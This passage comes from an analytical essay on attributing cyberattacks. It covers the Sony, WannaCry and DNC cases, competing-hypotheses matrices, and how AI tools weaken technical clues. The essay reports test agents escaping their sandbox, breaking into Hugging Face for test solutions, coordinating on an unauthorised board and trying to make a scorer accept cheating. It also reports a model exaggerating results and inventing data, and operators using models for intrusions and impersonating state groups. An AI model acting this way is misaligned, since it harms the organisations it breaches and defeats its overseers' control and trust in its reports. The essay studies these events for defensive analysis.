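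In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the intruders had sometimes forgotten to hide their real IP addresses. This did not persuade the sceptics, and Richard Bejtlich, a security expert, thought nothing from the FBI would, because they distrusted the government. That was probably unfair to some of them, since the FBI had asked them to accept a conclusion without the data behind it. But sceptics have expectations too, and a low opinion of their own government can distort their judgement as much as a low opinion of North Korea.

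In 2018 American prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against a North Korean citizen, Park Jin Hyok. No court has tested its claims at trial, but it gave outsiders much more to examine than the FBI's first statement had, including links between email and social media accounts used in several operations.

With only the public evidence of December 2014, an ACH matrix would probably not have clearly supported one hypothesis over the others. The shared tools were consistent with North Korea or someone who had obtained its malware, and the demand about the film was consistent with almost anyone. That would have been a fair result for outsiders, but it would not have changed the FBI's conclusion, which drew on evidence outsiders lacked.

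ACH could also have improved the public argument by showing whether it depended on a single source. ReliaQuest notes that the technique often reveals such dependence, and gives the American claims about Sony as an example. An analyst could put "the FBI attributes it to North Korea" in its own row and check whether the conclusion holds without it.

### WannaCry

WannaCry is the only one of these disputes with published ACH matrices from the time. The first, by Digital Shadows, favoured the hypothesis that the attacker was an unsophisticated criminal who wanted money. SecurityBrief UK's *Digital Shadows on Wannacry* (2017) records the reasoning. Victims who paid reportedly did not get their files back, the targets showed no pattern, and a bug had left the operators with only three Bitcoin wallets for collecting ransoms.

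Digital Shadows also found reasons to doubt that a state was responsible. It expected a state that wanted to embarrass the NSA to push that story in the media, as the people behind the 2016 election leaks had pushed theirs. It expected a state that wanted disruption to choose its targets, as the Lazarus Group had in South Korea and the United States. These expectations about state behavior made North Korea look less likely.

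A month later, ReliaQuest (then called Digital Shadows) added new evidence, including reports that some of the first victims were in south-east Asia and that a native Chinese speaker had written the ransom note. The criminal now looked no more plausible as the culprit than a state trying to discredit the NSA.

Two analyses of Lazarus drew different expectations from the group's past. Digital Shadows found Lazarus hard to fit into the matrix because it had mainly spied and disrupted before 2016, but its more recent operations looked like bank robbery. It might be a unit of North Korean intelligence, or a criminal gang that sometimes worked for the state, so it could count as an example of three of the four hypotheses. Stirparo assumed that Lazarus would be after money because that had historically been its focus.

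The original list of hypotheses made matters worse because it left out a state that wanted money. Both criminal hypotheses involved money, while both state hypotheses involved disruption or embarrassment. Stirparo filled this gap by adding a column for Lazarus, but two things counted against that hypothesis. Failing to restore files would discourage later victims from paying, and the bug was out of character for a group that usually wrote better code. A commentator in SC Magazine's *WannaCry attribution* used Digital Shadows' method and also doubted that state-sponsored hackers were so amateurish.

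The American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea later in 2017, and the complaint against Park covers both WannaCry and the Sony attack. If that attribution is right, as seems likely, ACH made these analysts' answers worse, or at least failed to correct them. The analysts might have done better if they had given more weight to what they already knew about North Korea. Lazarus had recently turned to stealing money, and an early version of WannaCry shared code with its tools. Those facts justified a substantial prior that Lazarus was responsible, and the clumsiness of one operation should not have cancelled that prior.

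### The Democratic National Committee

The argument over the 2016 intrusion at the Democratic National Committee (DNC) mixes up who broke in, who leaked the documents, and what Vladimir Putin wanted. The evidence about who broke in was good from early on. According to Defense One (2025), the FBI contacted the DNC in September 2015 about a breach that it attributed to a Russian actor. The DNC called in CrowdStrike the following spring. CrowdStrike found two intruders and on 14 June 2016 publicly identified them as APT28 and APT29, groups it tied to Russian espionage. Several other security companies agreed.

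The next day, an online persona called Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be the hacker and offered documents as proof. This was a counter-attribution, in which an accused state gives its own account of who was responsible. Russia's state-funded broadcaster RT spread the claim. Security specialists had recognised Guccifer 2.0 as a probable front by late July, but the US government did not formally accuse Russia until October. Egloff attributes much of the delay to officials' fear of seeming to interfere in the election, and thinks it gave the intruders an opportunity to promote their version. In a September debate, Donald Trump suggested that the culprit might be Russia, China or an individual hacker.

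Having the documents was poor evidence that the source was a lone hacker, because a GRU officer posing as one would have had them too. An ordinary denial is even weaker evidence, since guilty and innocent states both issue them. Analysts using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would have needed a column for a Russian service posing as an independent hacker, but the specialists who recognised the front evidently did so without one.

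In July 2018 American prosecutors indicted GRU officers for the intrusion and for running Guccifer 2.0. According to the indictment, the officers searched for several English phrases hours before the persona used them in its first post. These searches are far more diagnostic than Cyrillic text or Moscow working hours, but investigators needed access to the officers' activity to find them.

The intelligence agencies had separated the question of who broke in from the question of who leaked the files better than the public debate did. In a September 2016 assessment that ODNI (2025) has since released, they had high confidence that Russian intelligence was behind the break-in and thought it had "probably" arranged at least some of the leaks. The FBI and the NSA agreed that the leaks were "consistent with what we might expect" from Russia, but they had low confidence in attributing them to Russia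 because they lacked the technical details to connect the published files to Russian operators.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) concerns a later assessment, which the agencies completed on 30 December 2016. DiResta (2025) notes in *Retconning 'Russiagate'* that the reviewers concentrated on one sentence, the judgement that Putin had "aspired" to help Trump win. They did not dispute that Russia was behind the intrusion, and they called the overall assessment defensible.

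| Question | Judgement in 2016 | Position of the 2025 CIA review |
|---|---|---|
| Who broke into the DNC? | Russian intelligence, with high confidence | Raised no objection |
| Did Putin want to undermine faith in the election and harm Hillary Clinton? | Yes, with high confidence | Multiple high-quality sources supported this |
| Did Putin aspire to help Trump win? | Yes, with high confidence at the CIA and FBI and moderate confidence at the NSA | Moderate confidence fitted the evidence better |

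The "aspired" judgement relied heavily on one secret report. A senior CIA officer said of a key clause in it that "five people read it five ways", although the reviewers thought the authors' reading fitted the raw intelligence best. Most analysts also reasoned that harming Clinton meant helping Trump, because only one of them could win. The reviewers found this sensible but noted that it was an inference. The authors had left out a little credible reporting that suggested Putin was more ambivalent.

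The process made it hard to consider alternatives. The main authors had less than a week to write a draft. Before they began, newspapers had reported that the agencies believed Russia wanted Trump to win, which the reviewers thought could have anchored the analysis. The CIA's director, John Brennan, then told staff that agency heads strongly agreed about Russia's intent, one business day before analysts from the different agencies held their only meeting to go through the draft. Agency heads also overrode the objections of CIA managers and attached a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unsubstantiated claims about Trump and Russia. The main text referred to it in support of the "aspired" judgement.

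The review has its own political background, since John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, ordered it. The reviewers also did not reinvestigate the intrusion. Still, officials looking for faults in the assessment had reason to attack the attribution if they thought it was weak. The same applies to ODNI's *Intelligence Community suppression of intelligence*, a hostile memo from July 2025 that accuses earlier officials of manipulating intelligence but acknowledges evidence that the Russian government directed the hacking.

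Much of that memo concerns yet another question, whether Russia tried to tamper with the voting. In September 2016 an ODNI official had circulated draft wording that Russia probably was not trying to manipulate election systems but probably was stealing party data and leaking selected items. Doubts about election tampering therefore do not extend to the theft and leaks.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would have added little to the attribution of the intrusion, but it suits the question of motive. The analysts could have compared the hypothesis that Putin wanted Trump to win with the hypothesis that he expected Clinton to win and wanted to weaken her. Attacks on Clinton fit both hypotheses. The matrix would have shown how much the judgment depended on the secret report, and it would have needed a row for the reports of ambivalence. But ODNI's standards already required the analysts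 to assess alternatives, and they ran out of time to do it properly. They might also have skipped a compulsory matrix, or filled it in to match what their directors had already announced.

### Why the arguments continue

Governments can't easily end such disputes by publishing evidence. Egloff thinks the details the FBI published in the Sony case weakened its claim, because critics could explain each one differently. Rid and Buchanan, who want governments to publish more, would presumably answer that the FBI published too little. Both views may be right, since critics can find other explanations for a few isolated clues but would find it much harder to explain away the connected account in the 2018 complaint.

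Secrecy makes it easier for the accused state and its friends to dispute an attribution. Russia expressed sympathy with North Korea in the Sony case and complained that the United States had shown no direct evidence. Guccifer 2.0 reappeared in January 2017, after the US government had published its assessment, to claim that the evidence was false. It is often enough for an accused state if people conclude that nobody can really know who did it, even if they don't believe its own story.

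Governments have responded by making accusations together. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which mainly targeted Ukraine, caused damage around the world. Ukraine quickly blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The following February the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand publicly blamed Russia too. Britain's attorney general argued that an attribution becomes more certain as more states take part in it.

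Agreement among states strengthens an attribution only if they assess the evidence separately. According to Egloff, New Zealand joined the joint condemnation of the Russian military without making its own assessment, and Canada blamed actors in Russia rather than the military. An analyst who sees five attributions to the Russian military should therefore count three at most.

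## What AI tools do to the evidence

In all of those disputes, people wrote the malware and typed most of the commands. When an AI system does that work, some of the traces on the victim's network come from the model and reveal little about the person who instructed it. AI weakens evidence of what an intruder can do much more than evidence of what the intruder wants.

### Language, code and skill

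Language was easy to fake before AI, but a forger still needed someone who could write the language convincingly. A language model can now supply slang on request, so a clue like the Spanish slang in the Careto malware would be much weaker evidence today. Clumsy English in a phishing email has also become a less useful clue, since any foreign writer can have a model correct it.

Operators still have to instruct the model in some language, and many will use their own. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes one of the operators in the Russian espionage case as a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". But a victim who has only the finished emails and malware can't see the operator's instructions.

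Code style now often identifies a model instead of a programmer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass break-in using a previously unreported software flaw. Google's analysts had high confidence that AI had helped to find and exploit the flaw. Their attack script contained long teaching-style explanations, a textbook layout and a made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but they do little to identify who used the model, because models write this way for everyone.

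Some AI-written code reveals what its operator asked for. Google's analysts found two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organisations, and they link the attacks to Russia. Both families contain large amounts of harmless filler, probably as camouflage. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether daylight saving time is in force, and CANFAIL has comments marking certain blocks of code as unused. The operators evidently asked for filler and didn't remove the comments. A habit like that might link two pieces of malware to the same operators, though it wouldn't identify their government.

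AI tools weaken file fingerprints as evidence more than they weaken style. The Russian operators' agents kept rebuilding their malware, so a fingerprint taken from one victim may not match any file at the next.

Skill may lose more of its value as evidence than anything else. Anthropic writes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Its examples include a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator, all of whom sustained campaigns against several victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. These cases show that a lone operator can now look like a state service, but Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so an analyst can't use them to estimate how often this happens. The analyst needs that frequency to estimate a likelihood ratio.

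The study of 832 banned accounts covers far more operators but is less directly relevant to the question. Guru and colleagues found that the median account had used Claude for 16 ATT&CK techniques. Five years ago, they say, using that many might have been a sign of a well-resourced operation. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

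Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of that score, and the number of techniques correlated at 0.27 with risk, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It differed in how its operators had connected the steps so that AI could carry them out in sequence, and ATT&CK has no entry for connecting steps in this way.

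These correlations concern risk, and Guru and colleagues did not test whether skill distinguishes state operators from everyone else. They also counted only what people asked Claude to do, which may be a small part of what those people can do. The study is therefore a good reason not to infer state involvement from a long list of techniques, but it doesn't measure how much weaker that inference has become.

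Skill still matters when an operation needs something a model can't provide, such as the centrifuges Stuxnet's makers needed for testing. AI also doesn't prevent carelessness. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report ran a large automated search for leaked passwords and keys, yet exposed the address of one of their servers and the access codes for several of their Telegram bots. Mistakes like these can still lead investigators to a person, as the Silk Road operator's did.

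### Pace and working hours

A fast intrusion used to suggest a large or well-practised team. In one criminal case reported by Anthropic, the intruder went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, recorded more than 17,000 actions by an intruder that spread through its systems over a weekend in July 2026. Such speed is good evidence that software was running the intrusion, but weak evidence of who started it. A slow intrusion is also hard to interpret, because an operator can tell an AI agent to wait.

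Working hours were already weak evidence, and they become weaker as people do less of the work. An agent can run all night, or keep Shanghai office hours if its operator wants investigators to suspect China. The operator's own hours show only when they intervene. In the Russian case, people intervened mainly to adjust the instructions that drove the automated work. The times of those changes might still indicate a time zone, but they would appear in provider logs and not necessarily on the victim's network.

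The hours when an operation is active keep most of their value as evidence if AI only assists, because a person is still at the keyboard, but they have almost none if the operation is autonomous.

### Servers and targets

AI makes servers easier to replace. The Russian operators' AI agents chose and registered internet domains and set up the computers that sent the bait emails. Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw APT27, a group it links to China, use Google's Gemini model to help build software that probably managed a relay network, which passes traffic through other people's routers and mobile connections to hide its origin.

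When attackers use more disposable servers, they leave fewer links between intrusions. But they still have to rent each server, steal access to it or own it, so records of how they obtained it are about as useful as before. Automated setup might even create new links if an agent configures every server in the same unusual way.

AI changes the choice of target less than it changes other evidence. The agents could rebuild the Russian operators' malware, but people still decided whom to spy on. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and a recurring interest in military drones. Exceptions included a government body in South-East Asia concerned with shipping and a technology authority in North Africa. The overall pattern still fits Russian interests, whether people or AI wrote the code.

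The choice of target is somewhat weaker evidence of who carried out an attack than it used to be. AI makes it easier to steal papers as a decoy to mislead investigators. Criminals also use AI to search the internet for any system they can break into, and a victim found this way may have been chosen only because it was vulnerable.

As the technical clues weaken, analysts rely more on the choice of target, the clue most influenced by their expectations about rival states. An analyst who can no longer rely on malware or the attacker's skill may conclude that state A was responsible because it had a motive. A formal method would then have to control more bias with less independent evidence.

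### New traces

AI-enabled operations also leave evidence that older ones didn't, such as the prompts contained in some malware. PROMPTSPY, a spying tool for Android phones, sends Google's Gemini model a fixed set of instructions and a description of what is on the screen, then acts on the reply. Analysts could compare the wording of such prompts in different malware samples, much as they already compare code.

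Agents also need configuration files, which an operator may leave on a server. Google Threat Intelligence Group found intruders experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains material on more than 85,000 software flaws, which a Chinese platform collected between 2010 and 2016. Finding that add-on would favour the hypothesis that the operator reads Chinese, but only slightly, because anyone can download it from the code-sharing site GitHub.

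API keys look more promising. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model through a particular account. If investigators find one in malware or on a server, the AI company can look up the account and read its records, but the account may belong to another victim. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from companies they had broken into, and used one of them for about three weeks in attacks on other organisations. Tracing that key would lead investigators to the company it was stolen from, just as the traffic in Lin's example leads to Karen.

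Operators can also hide among other users. Google's analysts saw one group linked to China using software that combines accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single relay. Another tried a script that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. When people share such a pool of accounts, one account may contain the work of several operators, and each AI company sees only part of any one operation.

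Many of the traces that AI tools leave are as easy to plant as older kinds. An intruder can leave a prompt in Mandarin as easily as a code comment. Provider logs are harder to forge because the intruder doesn't control them, but few outsiders have access to them.

### One model, five state groups

Analysts rely on TTPs partly because people find it hard to change their working habits, but an AI agent can change its methods when it receives new instructions. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) describes 20 simulated intrusions that tested how well an agent could imitate a known group.

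The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. It received a profile of one of five groups, written from that group's page in ATT&CK: APT28, APT29 or Sandworm from Russia, APT41 from China, or Lazarus from North Korea. On each network, the rest of the operator's instructions were the same for all five. Each version attacked two practice networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. It faced each of two AI defenders once on each network, and the defenders had half an hour to prepare.

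All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, but the attackers made almost no progress on the other network, which was divided into separate sections. Balassone and colleagues then checked how many of the techniques used on the company network appeared in the profile that the agent was supposed to imitate.

| Assigned group | Techniques observed | Found in that group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
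| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake these agents for the real groups, and their paper's subtitle is "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution". Their figures can't support that, because they don't report how well each agent matched the wrong profiles. If the APT28 agent matched APT29's profile equally well, its techniques would give an analyst no reason to choose APT28 over APT29. Working along the rows of an ACH matrix, which means checking each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, is meant to prevent this omission.

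The paper's lists suggest that matches with the wrong profiles would be high. More than half of the techniques it marks as matches for APT28 are also in its APT29 profile. For each of the APT28, APT29 and APT41 agents, it names one later technique as characteristic, but its results show each of these techniques under at least one other profile, and the APT28 technique under all five.

Balassone and colleagues also argue nearly the opposite, that analysts can't tell the groups apart because the agents all behave alike. No agent used more than about a third of the relevant techniques in its profile, and the researchers write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". All 20 intrusions began with the same techniques for scanning the network and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten attacks on the company, the agents took over the same security tool, which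 isn't in any group's profile.

Successful imitation could lead an analyst to blame the wrong state, whereas generic behaviour should leave the analyst unable to name one. The experiment gives better evidence of the second problem.

Even the agents' shared first step, scanning the network, may not be an effect of AI. Every agent had the same starting point, the same tools and no knowledge of the network. Human hackers in that position might well have scanned first too, but the experiment had no human group for comparison. Saha and colleagues found that the published habits of real groups already overlapped a great deal.

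Nobody asked an analyst to attribute any of the 20 intrusions, but an analyst would have had reason to doubt the imitation. The agents never got in through phishing emails, used no custom malware, and did not encrypt their communications or cover their tracks. Several of the real groups are known for doing these things. An analyst who asked what evidence to expect if Lazarus were responsible would have noticed that it was missing.

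Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which builds the agent software used in the experiment, so they have an interest in showing how capable such agents are. The researchers counted techniques from reports that the attacking model had drafted, although a person checked the reports against the logs. In a preliminary test with different agent software, two of the five profiles, APT28 and APT29, again matched at rates between 55% and 80%.

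The gaps in the imitation may not last, so it would be unwise to rely on them. In Anthropic's Russian case, agents were already rebuilding custom malware, and newer models are more capable than Opus 4.6. A careful human operator could also fill in what the agent left out.

The experiment by Balassone and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. A match with a group's published habits should count for little on its own, because an AI agent can now partly imitate them from a few pages of instructions. Unpublished habits, custom tools and behaviour over months may still distinguish groups, but the experiment did not test them. Balassone and colleagues could improve the test without running another intrusion by comparing each agent with all five profiles. They could then remove the names from logs of simulated and real intrusions and ask analysts who was responsible.

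### When there is no hostile operator

The three hypotheses about the stolen aircraft designs all assume that somebody wanted to steal them, but an AI agent can break into a network without being told to.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the clearest example. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and said it did not know which model had powered the system. The company named no suspect, but it wrote of an "attacker", reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open one without restrictions. Both possibilities suggest that someone deliberately misused AI. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) mentioned the AI tools that nation-state hackers and cybercriminals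 were starting to develop.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The models had been taking an internal cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of their isolated environment and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material relevant to the test, including solutions. OpenAI calls their actions unintended.

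METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack over several days that involved about 1,200 AI agents. The agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board, and had also spent days trying to make the test's scoring program accept their cheating. METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff and a researcher working with them, Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings under the same title.

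For a while, OpenAI did not know that its agents had done this. Its monitoring had flagged suspicious activity from the tests on 27 June, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk by OpenAI. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company whether OpenAI was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

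Better analysis of techniques would probably not have produced the answer sooner. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy. The better clues were the agents' software, which Hugging Face thought looked like a security research tool, and their interest in AI test material. Either clue might have suggested that the activity was a test, but only to someone already considering that possibility.

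Assuming a hostile operator can also affect how analysts read the rest of the evidence. Hugging Face reported that it had separated real damage from "decoy activity". Some of that activity may just have been agents failing, since OpenAI lists many unsuccessful attempts. Analysts who assumed an enemy was responsible could mistake a test agent's trial and error for deception.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. These cases justify adding the hypothesis that an agent exceeded its instructions and nobody intended the break-in whenever an intrusion shows signs of AI. The prior for this hypothesis should depend on the victim. This explanation is a serious possibility for a company that hosts AI test material, but much less likely for a firm that designs military aircraft.

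Analysts also need to make the runaway-agent hypothesis testable, as they do with a false flag. If a runaway agent was responsible, the stolen material should relate to a task the agent had been given, nobody should try to sell or exploit the material, and some organisation should have records of the agent running at the time. A government caught spying could claim that its own test had gone wrong, but without such records that claim would be as weak as any other denial.

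Here too, answering one of Lin's three questions does not answer the others. Investigators can identify the machines and the organisation responsible for them, but no person at a keyboard launched the intrusion. It is also not straightforward to say on whose behalf the agents acted, because they were working on a task OpenAI had set, but in a way OpenAI did not want.

### The stolen aircraft designs again

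AI changes the hypothetical case of the stolen aircraft designs, even if the suspects are still state A (H1), another state posing as A (H2) and a non-state actor (H3).

Suppose capable AI agents are now widely available, and the analysts raise the probability of each of the first three clues in the table below to 0.4 under H3. The other probabilities stay the same.

| Evidence | H3 before | H3 with AI | H1 against H3 before | H1 against H3 with AI |
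|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: comments in A's language | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| E2: TTPs that match a group with ties to A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| E3: unknown flaw | 0.05 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.25 |
| E4: a target that A is thought to want | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| **All four multiplied** | **0.0002** | **0.0128** | **540** | **8.4** |

The evidence once favoured state A over a non-state actor by 540 to 1, and now favours it by about 8 to 1. Ruth, who suspected A from the start, lowers her probability for A only from 96.5% to 92.8%, with 3.3% for an impostor and 3.9% for a non-state actor. Omar, who initially thought a criminal most likely, now assigns 60.1% to A, 15.0% to an impostor and 24.9% to a non-state actor, up from 0.5%.

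The clues once brought Ruth's and Omar's answers much closer together. Now the clues are weaker and narrow the gap less, so the final answers depend more on the priors, and getting the priors right matters more.

The new figures are invented, and 0.4 may be too high for E1. AI makes it easy to write comments in A's language, but a thief who only wants money has little reason to do so. If E1 stays at 0.2, Omar's probability for a non-state actor is about 14%. The increase for E3 has some support from a case in which criminals had a previously unknown flaw that Google's analysts traced to AI, but one case can't show how often this happens.

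In an ACH matrix, the analysts would probably now rate E1, E2 and E3 as consistent with all three hypotheses. They would set such evidence aside in step 4, leaving only E4. The total for a non-state actor would then rise from −5 to −1, while the totals for state A and an impostor would stay at 0 and −1.

Omar's probability that State A is innocent has doubled from about 20% to 40%, but A still leads the ranking by one point. Anyone who reads only the ranking would therefore think that AI had made no difference to the case against A. The total for a non-state actor has improved by four points, but those points don't correspond to any particular change in probability. The whole ranking also now depends on the choice of target.

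The calculation has a problem because it treats the first three clues as independent. If a criminal tells an agent to imitate A's hackers, that one instruction may produce the comments, the habits and the search for an unknown flaw. Once analysts know that the criminal gave this instruction, they should not be surprised to find the second and third clues.

If the clues are independent, the chance of seeing all three under H3 is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, but it rises to 40% if one persona always produces them together. The clues may also occur together under the other two hypotheses, since A's own hackers and a competent impostor would each tend to leave a consistent set. The last row of the table below assumes the greatest possible overlap under each hypothesis, which makes the chance of seeing all three 50% under H1 and H2 and 40% under H3. The percentages are for state A, an impostor and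 a non-state actor, in that order.

| Assumption | H1 against H3 | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, independent clues | 540 | 96.5%, 3.4%, 0.1% | 79.6%, 19.9%, 0.5% |
| With AI, independent clues | 8.4 | 92.8%, 3.3%, 3.9% | 60.1%, 15.0%, 24.9% |
| With AI, clues go together only under H3 | 1.35 | 76.9%, 2.7%, 20.3% | 26.0%, 6.5%, 67.5% |
| With AI, clues go together under every hypothesis | 3.75 | 88.4%, 3.2%, 8.4% | 45.8%, 11.5%, 42.7% |

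Omar's probability for state A could therefore range from 26% to 60%, depending on how the clues are related. Analysts using ACH avoid this error if they set the three clues aside. If they leave the clues in the matrix with minuses against a non-state actor, they count one instruction three times.

More traces of the same kind would not help, since the persona could have produced those too. The analysts need evidence from outside the persona, such as who paid for the servers or what the operator told the agent to do. An instruction to imitate A's hackers would be strong evidence that A was not responsible, because A's own hackers have little reason to give it. The analysts are unlikely to find that instruction on the victim's network, but the company that runs the model may have it in its logs.

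## Can outsiders check attributions made by AI companies?

In the aircraft case, an instruction to imitate state A's hackers would be strong evidence that A was innocent, but perhaps only the company that runs the model would have it. AI companies can therefore make attributions that nobody else can. So far, outsiders have been able to check these attributions only partly, and mainly when the same intruders also left evidence elsewhere.

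### What provider logs add

An AI company can see every target that an operator gave its model, including those the operator failed to break into, while a victim can study only the intrusion it suffered. In the campaign it disclosed in November 2025, Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets but confirmed only a handful of break-ins. In the Russian espionage case, its count of more than 20 organisations covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live intrusions. Such a list is better evidence of an intruder's interests than any single victim, who may just have been easy to break into.

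The logs also help distinguish the operator's activity from the AI's. In an example from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Those few minutes probably appear only in the logs, and an analyst needs them to estimate the operator's working hours.

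Prompts can reveal what an operator wanted and sometimes who the operator was, but operators lie to models. The operators in the November case told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. An operator who wanted China blamed could just as easily write in Chinese and ask for documents that would interest the Chinese government.

Claude's replies need checking too. In the same campaign it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, including passwords that did not work. A log of a successful break-in is weak evidence until someone confirms the break-in with the victim.

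### How operators keep out of the logs

An attacker who uses a stolen API key is working from an account in someone else's name. A French-speaking hacktivist described in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners, but Anthropic could still study the prompts.

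Resellers, some of them large companies, cause a similar problem. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, reports Anthropic's finding that the Chinese AI labs Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. One forwarded request included surveillance footage of an individual and came from a user probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). An analyst who looked only at the account would have attributed that request to an AI lab.

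Each company also sees only how its own models are used, as Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025. If operators run a model on their own machines, no outside company has logs of that use.

### The case against GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published a 13-page report and a blog post about the campaign by the group it called GTG-1002. The report explains in some detail how the attacks worked. People chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, mostly with freely available security tools, and people approved the important steps. Anthropic also had evidence that the group handed its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted.

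The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic's report does not explain why the company thought the group was Chinese or worked for a state. The article also quotes Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, who was not familiar with the report but complained of "accusations made without evidence". The complaint had some force, because Anthropic had published no evidence for the attribution.

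Some of its reasons came out when Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*:

- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.
- Its targets closely matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
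- It mostly worked from nine to six and did not work at weekends.
- It appeared to do nothing during a Chinese holiday that fell in the middle of the operation.

Klein added that there was other evidence he could not disclose.

The first two reasons depend on what analysts already believed about China. The overlaps are evidence only if somebody attributed the earlier groups correctly, and the targets are evidence only if Anthropic understands the ministry's goals. The calendar is the only public evidence that does not rest on an earlier judgement about a rival state.

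The holiday may be the best of these clues, because people in Manila and Perth share Shanghai's office hours but do not take most Chinese holidays. Its value depends on how often the group was idle on ordinary weekdays. Suppose a team in China has a 90% chance of being idle on the holiday. If the group was idle on one ordinary weekday in ten, a quiet holiday is nine times as probable for a team in China as for a team elsewhere. If it was idle on one weekday in three, the ratio is only 2.7.

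The CyberScoop article does not name the holiday, so outsiders can't check which other countries were at work that day. Anthropic could use its logs to publish a chart of the group's activity by day without revealing any prompts.

### What the critics asked for

The most prominent complaint was that the report lacked indicators of compromise. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it had none and that the techniques in it were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. Murray contrasts the report with a recent publication by American and allied agencies on Chinese espionage, which included detailed indicators.

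Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. He told CyberScoop that the company simply had not wanted to give them to everyone, which is more a preference than a reason. Anthropic could have argued that published indicators warn intruders which servers to abandon, but it had banned the group's accounts weeks earlier, so the operators already knew that somebody had noticed them. Anthropic could more easily defend withholding the evidence about who the operators were, because publishing it could teach the next group what to hide.

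Indicators would have let other companies find the same intruders and compare them with known groups, but they would not have settled the attribution, because a list of server addresses doesn't identify a government. In *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, a column for SC Media, Mike Bell of the security company Suzu Labs asked for indicators, statements from victims, confirmation from a government, analysis by outside researchers, and details of how Anthropic detected the group. Victims could confirm that the break-ins happened. Of the other sources, a government is the most likely to have separate evidence of who was responsible.

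Bell's column also shows how much outsiders depend on the company's figures. Bell repeats Anthropic's statement that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" and wonders how the group paid for so many. Nobody without the logs could have known the right number until Anthropic corrected it the day after publication. Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

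Few of the critics doubted that the group was Chinese. Most of the scepticism in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) concerns how much Claude did and whether any of it was new. The security researcher Dan Tentler, for instance, could not see why models would obey attackers 90% of the time when they frustrate everyone else. Outsiders can form an informed opinion about that by using the same models, but it is much harder for them to assess evidence that Anthropic has not published.

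### From "high confidence" to "suspected"

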